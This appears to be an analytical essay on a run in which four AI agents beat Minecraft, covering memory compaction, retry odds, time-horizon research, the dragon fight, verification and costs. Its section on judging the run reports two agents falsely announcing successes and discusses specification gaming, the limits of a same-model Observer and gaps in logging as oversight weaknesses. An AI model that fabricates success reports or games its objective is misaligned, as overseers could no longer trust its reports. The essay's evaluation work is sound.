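When the compaction came late instead of early, success fell from 52.9 to 34.6 percent in web research but rose from 64.0 to 86.1 percent in programming. A research agent's findings are mostly in its working text, while a programming agent's progress is also in its files. To separate the effects of the text and the files, Chen and colleagues had the agent continue some programming tasks without any summary, starting from either the saved files or the original ones.

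| Point of interruption | Original files, no summary | Saved files, no summary | Saved files and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50 percent | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75 percent | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

Late in a task, the saved files alone raised success by 56 percentage points, and the summary added another 14. Early on, adding the summary lowered success slightly. Minecraft resembles programming in that iron tools and lit portals remain in the world even when an agent forgets how it got them. Searching for a Nether fortress is more like web research, because the only record that a tunnel was searched and found empty is the agent's note.

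Summaries can also change the information they keep. Chen and colleagues found that some summaries in the failed attempts presented a guess as an established fact. This was more common when the agent failed early than when it ran out of actions. When a summary left out something critical, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work.

In these tests, some summaries distorted the task's goal or constraints even though the original instructions stayed in the working text word for word. The Minecraft objective was short and easy to keep, but the agents could more easily lose track of the current part of the plan, such as the fact that twelve eyes had to reach the stronghold and that bulicame was carrying them.

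One remedy is to check each line of a summary against its source. The method in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) keeps an entry only if its information came from the environment or from memory the agent had already accepted, and removes unsupported reasoning. In Minecraft, such a check would keep "the chest contained 15 pearls" if a program had printed it, but remove "the fortress is probably to the east" if the agent had only guessed.

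### The arithmetic of retries

Saved tools and notes make it cheaper to try again, and a long task depends heavily on that. Suppose each of the thirteen steps to the dragon had a 78 percent chance of success and the team had one attempt at each. The chance of completing all thirteen would be

0.78¹³ ≈ 0.04

or about 4 percent. Now allow three retries, which makes four attempts per step. A step fails only if all four attempts fail, so its chance of success is

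1 − 0.22⁴ ≈ 0.9977

and the chance of completing all thirteen is

0.9977¹³ ≈ 0.97

| Retries per step | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all thirteen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 52% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 87% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 97% |

The figure of 0.78 is only an illustration. It is the share of programs that ended without an error, but a program can end without an error and still fail at its task, and a step such as finding a fortress took many programs.

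The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and that the team can recover from every failure. Minecraft mostly allows recovery, because dead players come back and new blazes and Endermen appear. If bulicame had reached the twelve eyes too late, the team could have collected the materials again, though that might have taken hours.

It is less realistic to assume that retries are independent, because an agent that misunderstands a problem may fail in the same way every time. Suppose each step had a 5 percent chance of a misunderstanding that no retry could correct. Even with unlimited retries, the chance of completing all thirteen steps would be 0.95¹³, or about 51 percent. Shared notes help if they lead an agent to try something different, but they can also spread the misunderstanding to the whole team.

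### Research on long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for tasks without retries. If a model completes each step with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is approximately

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99 percent of its steps right has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9 percent right has an even chance of completing about 693. A small gain in accuracy allows a much longer task. The Minecraft agents could win only because a failed program didn't end the run. If all 2,783 programs had needed to work the first time, an even chance of winning would have required a failure rate of about one in 4,000.

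Sinha and colleagues measured how well models carry out a known plan by giving them a list of words, each paired with a number. Each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of an initial group of smaller models fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns.

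The models' own mistakes were part of the cause. The researchers changed earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones a model made. Larger models handled long text better, but earlier mistakes still made them less accurate.

The reasoning versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, are trained to reason before answering, and they stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Gemini 4 Argon also reasons before answering, so the early errors of models without reasoning are weak evidence of how it performs.

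Removing old history also helped the models that didn't reason, so compaction can help when it clears away failed attempts. Starting fresh had a similar effect on debugging in Adnan and Kuhn's work. An agent should keep the lesson from a failure but not every broken version of the code.

Code avoids much of the problem because an agent that writes a loop has to get the loop right once, instead of getting every addition right. The Minecraft agents still had to decide what to count and when to trust an old total.

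Sinha and colleagues' test is deliberately simple, with a plan supplied in advance and no chance to correct mistakes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses more realistic tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its main measure, the *time horizon*. METR times human experts on most of the tasks and estimates how long the rest would take them. It then runs each AI agent six times per task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

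A time horizon therefore measures difficulty, not how long an agent can keep working. The 27-hour Minecraft run doesn't give Gemini 4 Argon a 27-hour horizon. The human median of 45 hours doesn't give it a 45-hour horizon either, because ordinary players aren't experts working as fast as they can. METR also doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task. Gathering food and stone in Minecraft is closer to such a collection, because four players can divide it up, but other steps had to be done in order. For example, the team needed blaze powder before it could make an eye of ender.

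In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. An update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

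The models did worse when success was a matter of judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. Killing the dragon is much easier to check because the server records it, although the game has no score for the plan that leads to it.

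The exact horizons are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely increased between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those estimates could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

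Data from inside AI companies point to far shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a projection based on METR's measurements with figures from OpenAI and Google. The projection gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

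Naam took Google's figure from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the model that played Minecraft for more than a day. The two results can both be true. Work inside a company is often messy, and an 80 percent standard requires reliability, whereas the Minecraft team needed to kill the dragon only once and could keep its tools and notes through hundreds of failures.

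## When the code runs but the plan is wrong

Saved tools and notes let the agents try again with little effort, but trying again doesn't help if the plan would fail even with perfect code. A wrong plan is also harder to notice than a faulty program. A faulty program may stop with an error, and if it fails silently, checking the game's state can reveal the failure. Under a wrong plan, every program can run and every check can pass while the team gets no closer to its goal. The two slowest stretches of the run, in the Nether and the End, both had more to do with planning than with broken programs.

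### Getting blaze powder home

The fortress janesick found just under three hours into the run contained a *spawner*, a block that keeps producing monsters, in this case blazes. The agents built a shelter beside it that they called the South Pillbox. They had their first blaze rod at 4h17, and the spawner could supply more. Yet Faldor and colleagues report that the team took more than six hours to bring blaze powder back to the Overworld.

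The best-documented loss came when janesick burned to death carrying twelve blaze powder, enough for the whole End portal. A rod makes two powder, and a blaze drops a rod only about half the time, so the team would have had to kill about twelve more blazes to replace it. Items dropped in the Nether are also hard to recover, because fire and lava can destroy them and a player who dies there normally respawns in the Overworld and has to return through a Nether portal.

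How much a player carries, and for how long, can matter more than how well its programs fight. Suppose a player needs five minutes to get each rod, dies on average every 10.8 minutes (the average for the whole run) and loses everything it is carrying when it dies. If collecting a load takes T minutes without a death, and m is the average time between deaths, the expected time is

E = m(e^(T/m) − 1)

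Two players running the same combat code could take very different amounts of time to collect six rods. A player that collects all six in one go has to survive for 30 minutes, so it needs about 163 minutes on average. A player that puts each rod in a chest as soon as it gets one has to survive only five minutes at a time, so it needs an average of 6.4 minutes per rod, or 38 minutes for all six.

A chest at the fortress would probably not have saved janesick's twelve powder, because janesick reported that it was already on the way back. Two trips with six powder each would have risked only half the supply at a time.

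In another loss, a Ghast's fireball destroyed a pile of items. In response, auratian posted a rule, and janesick posted a root cause and a fix. A shared rule can change what all four players do, whereas repairing a program helps the player that runs it. A Ghast also blasted a gap in the bridge that the agents had built across a lava lake, and they patched it with basalt, a dark volcanic stone.

### Twelve eyes on one player

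On the way to the stronghold, the team again gave one player everything, and auratian drowned with all twelve Eyes of Ender.

The walk from the village to the calculated position is 1.3 km, or about five minutes at normal walking speed. At the run's average death rate, a player would have about a 37 percent chance of dying on a walk that long. Sharing the eyes among four players looks safer, but the portal needed all twelve:

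| | One carrier | Four carriers with three eyes each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all twelve arrive | 63% | 16% |
| Chance of losing all twelve | 37% | 2% |
| Average number lost | 4.4 | 4.4 |

These figures assume that the players die independently and that nobody recovers anything. Splitting the load among players prevents a total loss but makes some loss more likely. Having one player carry everything with a teammate close behind is a reasonable choice, and bulicame was close enough to help.

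bulicame recovered all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare, but its presence had a drawback too. Minecraft counts down the five minutes only while a player is near enough to keep the surrounding terrain active, so the countdown was running because bulicame was there.

### Fighting a dragon that kept healing

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that the agents spent about half the run fighting the dragon. They took more than half of that time to identify what was keeping it alive.

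| Event | Time into the run | Time since reaching the End |
|---|---|---|
| First player reaches the End | 13h33 | 0h00 |
| All four players jump into the void | About 17h30 | About 4 hours |
| auratian identifies the healing crystals | About 21h | About 7.5 hours |
| Last crystal destroyed | 26h34 | 13h01 |
| Dragon defeated | 27h14 | 13h41 |

Players enter the End on a small platform away from the main island. The agents built a bridge from it and a staircase up the island's cliff. The dragon killed them 69 times in all. Between attempts, they read its behaviour phase and wrote team rules against waiting on the arrival platform or approaching the dragon unless it was perched.

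Another rule dealt with a dragon that got stuck. Minecraft stops running a world when nobody is in it, so the agents could reset the dragon by leaving the End and coming back. The portal home stays closed while the dragon is alive, so the agents had their players jump into the void, which killed them and returned them to their beds in the Overworld. Human players use this shortcut too. About 17 and a half hours into the run, the agents had all four of their players jump within six minutes of one another to empty the End.

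Each of these rules dealt with a real problem, and together they probably helped the players survive longer. But surviving longer could not win the fight while the crystals stood. The dragon has 200 health points, and a crystal within range restores one point every half second. A perched dragon takes off once it has lost more than 50 points, which takes eight clean hits to the head with a diamond sword. Those hits do 56 points of damage, which a crystal can restore in 28 seconds, well under the average gap of 85 seconds between programs in this run.

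Suppose an agent writes a flawless program that waits for the dragon to perch, hits it eight times and gets the player away unharmed. The program could correctly report that the dragon's health fell from 200 to 144. But by the time the agent has read the report and sent another program, the dragon may be back at 200. Better timing or a safer retreat would not change that. To find the problem, the agent has to compare the dragon's health at the end of one attack with its health at the start of the next.

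Speedrunners can kill the dragon with crystals still standing because they use explosions, which do far more damage at once than a sword. A plan that relied on swords had to include destroying the crystals first.

### The dirt pillars

About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that the ten crystals kept healing the dragon to full health. It also worked out that a player could reach them with stacked dirt and bare hands.

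Dirt was a good climbing material for a team that kept dying, because a player that respawns with an empty inventory can dig it in the Overworld with bare hands. The End's islands are made of end stone, which yields nothing without a pickaxe, so a player that had lost its tools could not collect any.

The team destroyed all ten crystals over four hours and forty minutes, about 28 minutes each. Counting back from the last crystal puts the start at 21h54, so the agents may have needed most of an hour to act on the idea.

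The new plan also let the players keep making progress even if they failed many times. Damage to the dragon had been disappearing between attacks, but a destroyed crystal stays destroyed even if the player that punched it dies. After destroying the last crystal, the players needed only 39 minutes to kill the dragon, though bulicame was down to 2.5 health points by the end.

If the team had started on the crystals as soon as it reached the End, and everything else had gone the same way, it would have won about seven and a half hours earlier. At the run's average pace, the agents wrote about 760 programs in that time. The real saving would have been smaller, because they also used those hours to build the bridge and learn how the dragon attacked.

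### Why the diagnosis came so late

Guides to the fight usually tell players to destroy the crystals first. Faldor and colleagues don't explain why a model with so much information about Minecraft took so long to follow this rule.

The agents probably knew about the crystals, since earlier in the run they had used a less obvious fact to hunt Endermen. An Enderman teleports toward a player who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall, so it can't fit under a ceiling two blocks high. Three of the agents built low shelters in a Nether forest and let the Endermen come to them. Anyone with access to the model could check whether it knows about the crystals by asking it in a new conversation how to beat the dragon.

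Remembered knowledge should also have been enough for the crystals, because they heal the dragon in every world. Finding a fortress or a diamond is different, since their locations change from world to world. Danijar Hafner, who led the DreamerV3 work, told Scientific American that Minecraft is useful for testing AI because each game has a new random world, so a system can't just memorise a specific strategy.

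The agents may have been able to state the rule but failed to recall it when they needed it. A language model's next step depends heavily on the text in its context, and in the End that text repeatedly described deaths on the platform and a dragon that got stuck. An agent trying to explain a death on the platform will come up with a rule about the platform. auratian found the crystals when it worked out why the dragon was still at full health. The agents may have taken longer to look into the dragon's health because the dragon getting stuck also plausibly explained their lack of progress.

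Or the agents may have thought of the crystals early but believed they couldn't reach them. auratian pointed out that nobody needed a pickaxe, which suggests that someone had assumed they did. But Faldor and colleagues describe auratian as first finding why the dragon stayed at full health and then finding a way up, which makes it less likely that the whole team already knew the cause.

The agents' memory could also have been at fault. By the earlier rough estimate, each agent replaced its working text with a summary about once an hour, so a remark about crystals at 13h33 could have been summarized seven times before the diagnosis. Shared notes can also keep a poor plan in use. Once the notes recommended attacking the perched dragon, each agent that read them had a reason to improve that attack instead of questioning it.

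The researchers could test several of these explanations, because they recorded every program, its output and every chat message. They could search the records from before the twenty-first hour for mentions of the crystals. An early message about needing a pickaxe would suggest that the agents thought the crystals were out of reach. An early note that later disappeared would suggest that the agents forgot about them. If programs had printed the crystals in lists of nearby objects since the thirteenth hour, the agents had the information and didn't use it. The dragon's health readings would show how often an agent could have noticed that it was healing.

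Readers can't do this search because the paper prints only selected messages and charts the dragon's health only for the final fight. Even the full record might not show whether an agent considered the crystals. An agent could have rejected them in its reasoning without mentioning them in a program or message, and Faldor and colleagues don't list that reasoning among the things they recorded. Further runs would be needed to test whether a single agent would have questioned the plan sooner.

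This most likely happened because the agents focused on surviving the next attack and didn't check whether the last one had done lasting damage. They were instructed to verify the result of each action, and an attack that takes 56 points off the dragon's health passes that check even if the damage doesn't last.

### Making an agent question its plan

Developers can build such a check into the harness. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes one for a game in which the player has to find three keys and open three locks. Before each action, the agent has to consider which move would best test its current hypotheses, and afterwards it can confirm, revise or discard them. The developer worked on the harness for about four months before Claude Opus 5 became the first model to finish the game with it. But the developer had changed the harness the night before that run,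 so the result doesn't show how much the hypotheses helped.

In the End, a useful hypothesis would have been that the agents could wear the dragon down by attacking it while it perched. If that were true, the dragon would have less health at the start of each new attack. One reading back at its full 200 would have been evidence against the hypothesis, and several would have been a good reason to drop it.

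More communication doesn't replace this kind of check. In the three-hour experiment that Y Combinator ran with 50 agents, the agents cut down almost every tree within reach of their starting point in the first 90 seconds, then spent the rest of the run in crowded shelters with too little food. They sent about 5,900 messages, or 39 per agent per hour, compared with about two in the Gemini run. They also kept a ration ledger, wrote rules and issued permits, but none of this ended the shortage.

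### The price of 605 deaths

The 605 deaths in about 109 player-hours come to one per player every 10.8 minutes, or one somewhere in the team every 2.7 minutes.

The dragon caused 69 of the 605 deaths, or 11 percent. The four players spent about 55 player-hours between first reaching the End and winning, so the dragon killed each of them about once every 48 minutes on average. If the players died at the same rate in this period as in the rest of the run, they died about 300 times, and the dragon caused fewer than a quarter of those deaths. The others could include falls, attacks by Endermen and deaths on the way back to the stronghold. Some of the 605 deaths, such as the four jumps into the void, were deliberate rather than mistakes.

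The team could keep going after so many deaths because a dead player lost little apart from its position and the items it was carrying. Its agent kept its notes, the chests and portals stayed where they were, and the other three players could carry on. The agents also learned how the dragon attacked by losing to it.

Minecraft also has a hardcore mode, in which a dead player can't return to life and keep playing. It locks the difficulty at Hard, but even at the death rate from this Easy run, the whole team would soon be gone. With four players who each survive 10.8 minutes on average, the expected time until the last one dies is

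10.8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 22.5 minutes

By that point, the actual team had iron tools and a bucket. For an even chance that at least one player would be alive after 27 hours, players would have to survive about 15 hours on average, roughly 80 times as long as they did in this run. This calculation shows how much safer the agents would have to be, but it doesn't predict how they would do, because agents that knew death was permanent would presumably take fewer risks.

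They would also need to work differently. Writing a program, watching it fail and repairing it works well when failure wastes only a few minutes, but badly when an action can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Before such a step, an agent has to test its code somewhere safe and question the plan. In hardcore mode, the team would have needed to think of the crystals before anyone entered the End, because a player can't leave while the dragon is alive except by dying.

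## Judging what the run shows

The objective was only to defeat the dragon, so the first thing to check is whether the dragon died, and the 605 deaths don't count against the win.

### The evidence for the kill

The Minecraft server's log shows that bulicame earned the advancement "Free the End" 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program. An *advancement* is an award the game gives a player for reaching a milestone, in this case killing the Ender Dragon. The server wrote this entry, so the win doesn't rest on an agent's own report. This matters because two agents in the run announced successes that hadn't happened.

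The entry alone wouldn't be enough, since anyone with operator rights on a server can grant an advancement or kill the dragon by typing a command. But Faldor and colleagues turned off cheat commands, and they report that none of the 2,783 programs used a server command. They recorded every program with its output, all chat and the full server log. The players' programs also read the dragon's health during the last fight, and a view of the End after the win shows the dragon egg, which appears only after the dragon dies.

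Outsiders have to take most of this on trust because the paper mentions no release of the programs or logs. AI Bengineering, by contrast, put the code and a dataset for its Claude run online. The printed excerpts allow one check. Eyes of Ender aim at a chunk corner in this version of Minecraft, and janesick's first ray passes within 0.015 blocks of one, so those numbers almost certainly came from a real game.

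### The rules and the Observer

The objective allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, so the players could jump into the void to leave the End. The general instructions barred agents from exploiting flaws in the environment or in how the researchers judged the result. Such exploits are a form of *specification gaming*, in which an agent meets the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. For example, an agent could make the server print "Free the End" while the dragon was still alive.

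The Observer had to check the players' claims and look for specification gaming and fabricated results. It could step in if a tool broke or the agents reached a usage limit, but its instructions did not allow it to change the game or help with strategy. It reported no specification gaming.

An outside referee would have provided stronger evidence, because the Observer ran on the same model as the players. This matters little for factual checks, such as whether janesick was alive when it reported that it was on its way back, but more for judgments about fairness, since the Observer would probably accept any trick that the players thought acceptable. Faldor and colleagues don't report how many false claims the Observer caught. In the two cases they describe, auratian corrected itself and gyldenia challenged janesick. Researchers could test the Observer by adding known violations to a copy of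 the records and counting how many it finds.

The researchers also manually reviewed a sample of the logs, but the paper doesn't give its size. Suppose they read 100 of the 2,783 programs, chosen at random. If the agents had cheated in 10 percent of the programs, the researchers would almost certainly have found an example. If the agents had cheated in only ten programs, the chance of finding one would have been about 30 percent. A sample without cheating is therefore good evidence that the agents didn't cheat habitually, but the review could easily have missed a single well-timed exploit.

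### Help from outside

Nobody gave the agents advice during the run, but each agent had a web search tool on its cloud machine. Faldor and colleagues state that none of the 2,839 programs from the whole session made a network request or referred to a web source, and that neither the chat nor the Observer's report mentions one. But a web search would have happened outside the game, so an agent could have used the tool without leaving a trace in any of these. A record of each agent's tool calls would show whether any agent did.

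The fight in the End suggests that the agents didn't look up much. They went about seven and a half hours without destroying the crystals, a step they would have found in a guide to the dragon. But a search could explain how auratian got the answer in the twenty-first hour. Searching wouldn't have broken any rule printed in the paper, and human players often look things up. It would mean, though, that the agents followed a guide for part of the route instead of relying on what the model already knew.

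Some press coverage makes the agents sound more independent of human tools than they were. Leong (2026), in *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours*, credits them with "multimodal reasoning", which usually means combining text with images or sound, but the game sent them only text. Leong also writes that they had no game-specific modifications, but Mineflayer is a game-specific tool. The paper's abstract more carefully rules out only "other" game-specific tools written by humans.

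### How much the stated limits matter

The server restarts are the least important limit that Faldor and colleagues list. The team lost at most 50 minutes, or 3 percent of the run, to the six restarts, counting both the pauses and any play they undid. A restart could even have helped the team by undoing a death.

The Easy difficulty setting matters more. A hit from the dragon's head takes 6 health points from an unarmoured player on Easy and 10 on Normal. Players have 20 points at full health, so they survive three hits on Easy but only one on Normal. bulicame finished the fight with 2.5 points left. The team might still have won on Normal, since the other players could have carried on and the Claude agent won on that setting, but the team would probably have needed more attempts.

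The agents perceived the game through code, which made winning easier in two ways. Their programs could see ore through rock from the start, and many public servers ban players who use software to do this. The model also didn't have to interpret a moving picture. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University who studies AI and games, said of SIMA 2 that playing in real time from visual input alone is "hard mode", according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

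The agents' prior knowledge of Minecraft limits how far the result applies to other games. Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier models play the card game Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times. It gave them the rulebook and a card database, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. The models showed very little sign of improving, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21. The Minecraft agents did learn from experience, for instance about Mineflayer's crafting quirk, but they were filling gaps in what they already knew about the game.

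Newer models do much better with unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness on games whose rules it had to discover. But those games are small, and none takes a day. It is unknown whether Gemini 4 Argon could finish something as long as Minecraft without knowing the route.

The most serious limit is that there was only one run. A single win is compatible with a wide range of success rates, even one as low as 5 percent, if a rate counts as plausible when it gives at least a 5 percent chance of the observed wins. The table shows the lowest plausible rate for an unbroken series of wins.

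| Wins without a loss | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |

The result is more convincing because this was the first run the researchers launched. If they had launched 20 runs and described only the best, a set-up with a 5 percent success rate would have had a 64 percent chance of producing at least one win.

### The claim to be first

Faldor and colleagues call the run, to their knowledge, the "first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents". They add that the agents had only the standard Mineflayer library, with no other tools written for the game and no scouting of the world beforehand. If these are conditions on the claim, it is consistent with the two earlier dragon kills the paper cites, because Malde's project used a speedrun seed and AI Bengineering's agent had 37 tools made for Minecraft. Otherwise, the claim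 is hard to defend, because the Claude agent had already played from the start of the game through to killing the dragon.

The claim is also limited to "AI agents". Alto Clef, a bot that follows steps its programmers wrote by hand, beat the game on its own in 2021.

Anyone can make a result a first by adding enough conditions, so the conditions have to matter. These matter because they determine how much of the programming people did in advance. But the Claude run met stricter conditions in other respects, with one player instead of four and a harder setting, so neither run met all of the other's conditions.

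Such claims can also be out of date by the time they are published. On 16 September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that GPT-6 Astra had got further in Minecraft than any previous AI system. AI Bengineering dates its dragon kill to 15 September, the day before.

### What the run cost

By the time they won, the four players had used about 1.35 billion input tokens and 16 million output tokens in their calls to the model. About 91 percent of the input came from a *cache*. Most of an agent's working text stays the same between calls, so the provider can store that part in processed form and charge less for reusing it. An average call contained only about 5,000 new tokens.

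Faldor and colleagues estimate the cost from Google's public prices:

| What the figure covers | Introductory price | Standard price |
|---|---|---|
| Four players, up to the win | About $520 | About $1,040 |
| Whole session, with the Observer and the day after the win | About $810 | About $1,620 |

The lower figure comes to about 19 cents per program, or just under $5 for each hour one player spent in the game. None of the figures is what Google paid to run the model, and they leave out the cost of the cloud machines and the researchers' time.

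Some reports mix up the two rows. Qué!'s *Gemini 4 en Minecraft* (2026) lists $810 alongside the 27 hours and 605 deaths, although that sum also covers another day of play and a fifth agent. InternetUA's *Ендер-дракон проти Gemini* (2026) gives $810 and $1,620 as the price of the experiment, just after describing the 27-hour run. Tom's Hardware gives the correct cost of the win, $520, which is close to the $571 it reported for GPT-6 Astra's 24-hour game of Portal.

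### Human players and NetHack

The four agents took 27 hours, compared with HowLongToBeat's median of 45 hours for one person. Together, though, they used 109 player-hours, about 2.4 times that median. Many people also explore and build on the way to the dragon, or are still learning the rules, while the agents had one goal and used a model with prior knowledge of the game.

By contrast, comparing the run with the speedrunning record of under seven minutes makes the team look worse than it should. The team took more than 230 times as long, but this was a first attempt. The record is the best of a huge number of attempts by speedrunners who practise the route and restart when a world looks unpromising.

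A closer comparison would be the time a human programmer takes to finish the game with the same library, the same starting point and no view of the screen. That time would measure how hard the game is to play by writing code, which neither of the published human figures measures.

Joseph Suarez, a researcher who develops software for reinforcement learning in games, objected that children beat the dragon in an afternoon and that the game NetHack is far harder. The first point is fair, since a child who knows the route and heads straight for the dragon can finish much faster than the median player. But children see the screen and react at once, whereas the agents wrote their programs more than a minute apart and had to plan each fight before it began, so a fight that is easy for a child isn't necessarily easy for them.

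NetHack is a dungeon game usually displayed as text characters in a terminal. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon, bring it back up and offer it to a god. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) attributes the game's difficulty to permanent death, scarce information and a "brutal intolerance for error". Suarez is right that NetHack is a harder test in one important way. A player who dies has to start a new game in a new dungeon, whereas the Minecraft team won despite dying 605 times.

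However, a language model had already won NetHack when Suarez made the comparison. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra finished the game on 21 September after 37,140 turns. It lost its first two games and won the third. Kenny had begun the year convinced that a model would need a carefully handmade harness, but Astra built its own, with helper code for tedious jobs and files for memory. The Gemini agents made the same kinds of aids for themselves, so the method can also work in a game where death is permanent.

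Ryan and colleagues are less impressed by such NetHack wins, including Astra's, and attribute them to lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. Kenny's Astra did play a Valkyrie, one of the easier roles. Kenny published the record of the win and reported the two losses, so readers can judge how much luck was involved.

### Whether the skills carry over to software work

Faldor and colleagues argue that complex software projects demand the same long-horizon coding and teamwork as the Minecraft run. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes a project that can help test this claim. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, had about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Anthropic's model Claude rewrote it in another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

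Both tasks were too long to fit in a model's context window and depended on running code, finding faults and trying again without losing track of the goal.

The Minecraft run is weak evidence about whether the agents can write code that other people could maintain. A Minecraft program has to work once, often for less than a minute, and the agents could throw most of theirs away. In a rewrite of software like Bun, every part has to keep working alongside all the others. The agents finished the game even though 22 percent of their programs ended in an error, but a new version of Bun with faults in 22 percent of its functions would be useless.

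The rewrite was also easier because the old program already showed what the new one had to do. The Minecraft agents had to work out which programs to write, and their worst delay came from a wrong plan. They also had no supervisor. An engineer watching the fight in the End might have pointed out the crystals within minutes.

Google (2026) provides better evidence that teams of agents can do long technical work outside games. It reports that teams running on Gemini 3.7 Flash solved seven open problems, working for hours or days. One was Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, and the teams verified their proof of it in the proof-checking language Lean. These results make Faldor and colleagues' claim more plausible, but they come from a different model and set-up.

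Gemini's players were ordinary coding agents that the researchers put into a game, so the run shows that tools for software work can carry over to Minecraft. NVIDIA makes a similar argument about AVO, an agent system that it used for software engineering before trying it on ARC-AGI-3. The company says that the method of making steady progress carries over, but knowledge of the subject doesn't. Neither case shows the reverse, that a model which does well at Minecraft will also do well at software. To test that, researchers would have to run many models on both and see whether the ranking stays the same.

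### The missing comparisons

The run had four agents, saved helpers, code as action and a familiar game all at once, so it can't show which of these the win depended on. Researchers could find out by changing one at a time:

| Comparison | What changes | What it would help explain |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Only the random world | How often the set-up wins |
| One agent against four | The number of players | Whether teamwork was worth the coordination |
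| No persistent helpers | The software erases saved functions after each program | How much the agents gained from reusing code |
| Fixed commands | The model picks from a menu instead of writing code | What code as action contributed |
| Altered rules | Recipes, or what monsters drop | How much the agents relied on remembered facts |

The comparison between four agents and one should also include a trial in which the lone agent gets as many model calls as the whole team, because four agents make about four times as many calls in the same time. Otherwise, a win for the team might only show that more computing helps. In the test without helper functions, the researchers would have to stop agents from saving them in workspace files and pasting them into every program.

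Server owners can easily alter the game's rules, including recipes and monsters' drops, with a small package of files. If an Eye of Ender required something other than blaze powder, a team working from memory would spend hours in the Nether for nothing, while a team that checked the recipe first would lose only minutes. Because Mineflayer would work as before, this change would also separate knowledge of Minecraft from knowledge of Mineflayer.

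Each comparison needs many runs. Ryan and colleagues at the software-testing company Antithesis report that their system finds a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80 percent of NetHack seeds. The system searches through possible games, so it isn't comparable to a player with one life, but it does have a success rate over many worlds, which the Minecraft result lacks.

Ten runs per version would be enough to detect a large effect. If the original set-up won nine of its ten runs and the version without helpers won three, chance would produce a gap at least that big only about one time in fifty. Nine wins against six would leave the question open, since chance would produce a gap at least that big about three times in ten. Researchers could learn more by comparing when each team reached each of the thirteen steps, because even losing runs would provide useful data.

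Cost is unlikely to prevent more runs. If every run cost as much as the first, running the original set-up and the four changed versions ten times each would cost about $26,000 at the introductory price. According to ARC Prize, obtaining GPT-6 Astra's single score of 62.7 percent cost the same amount.
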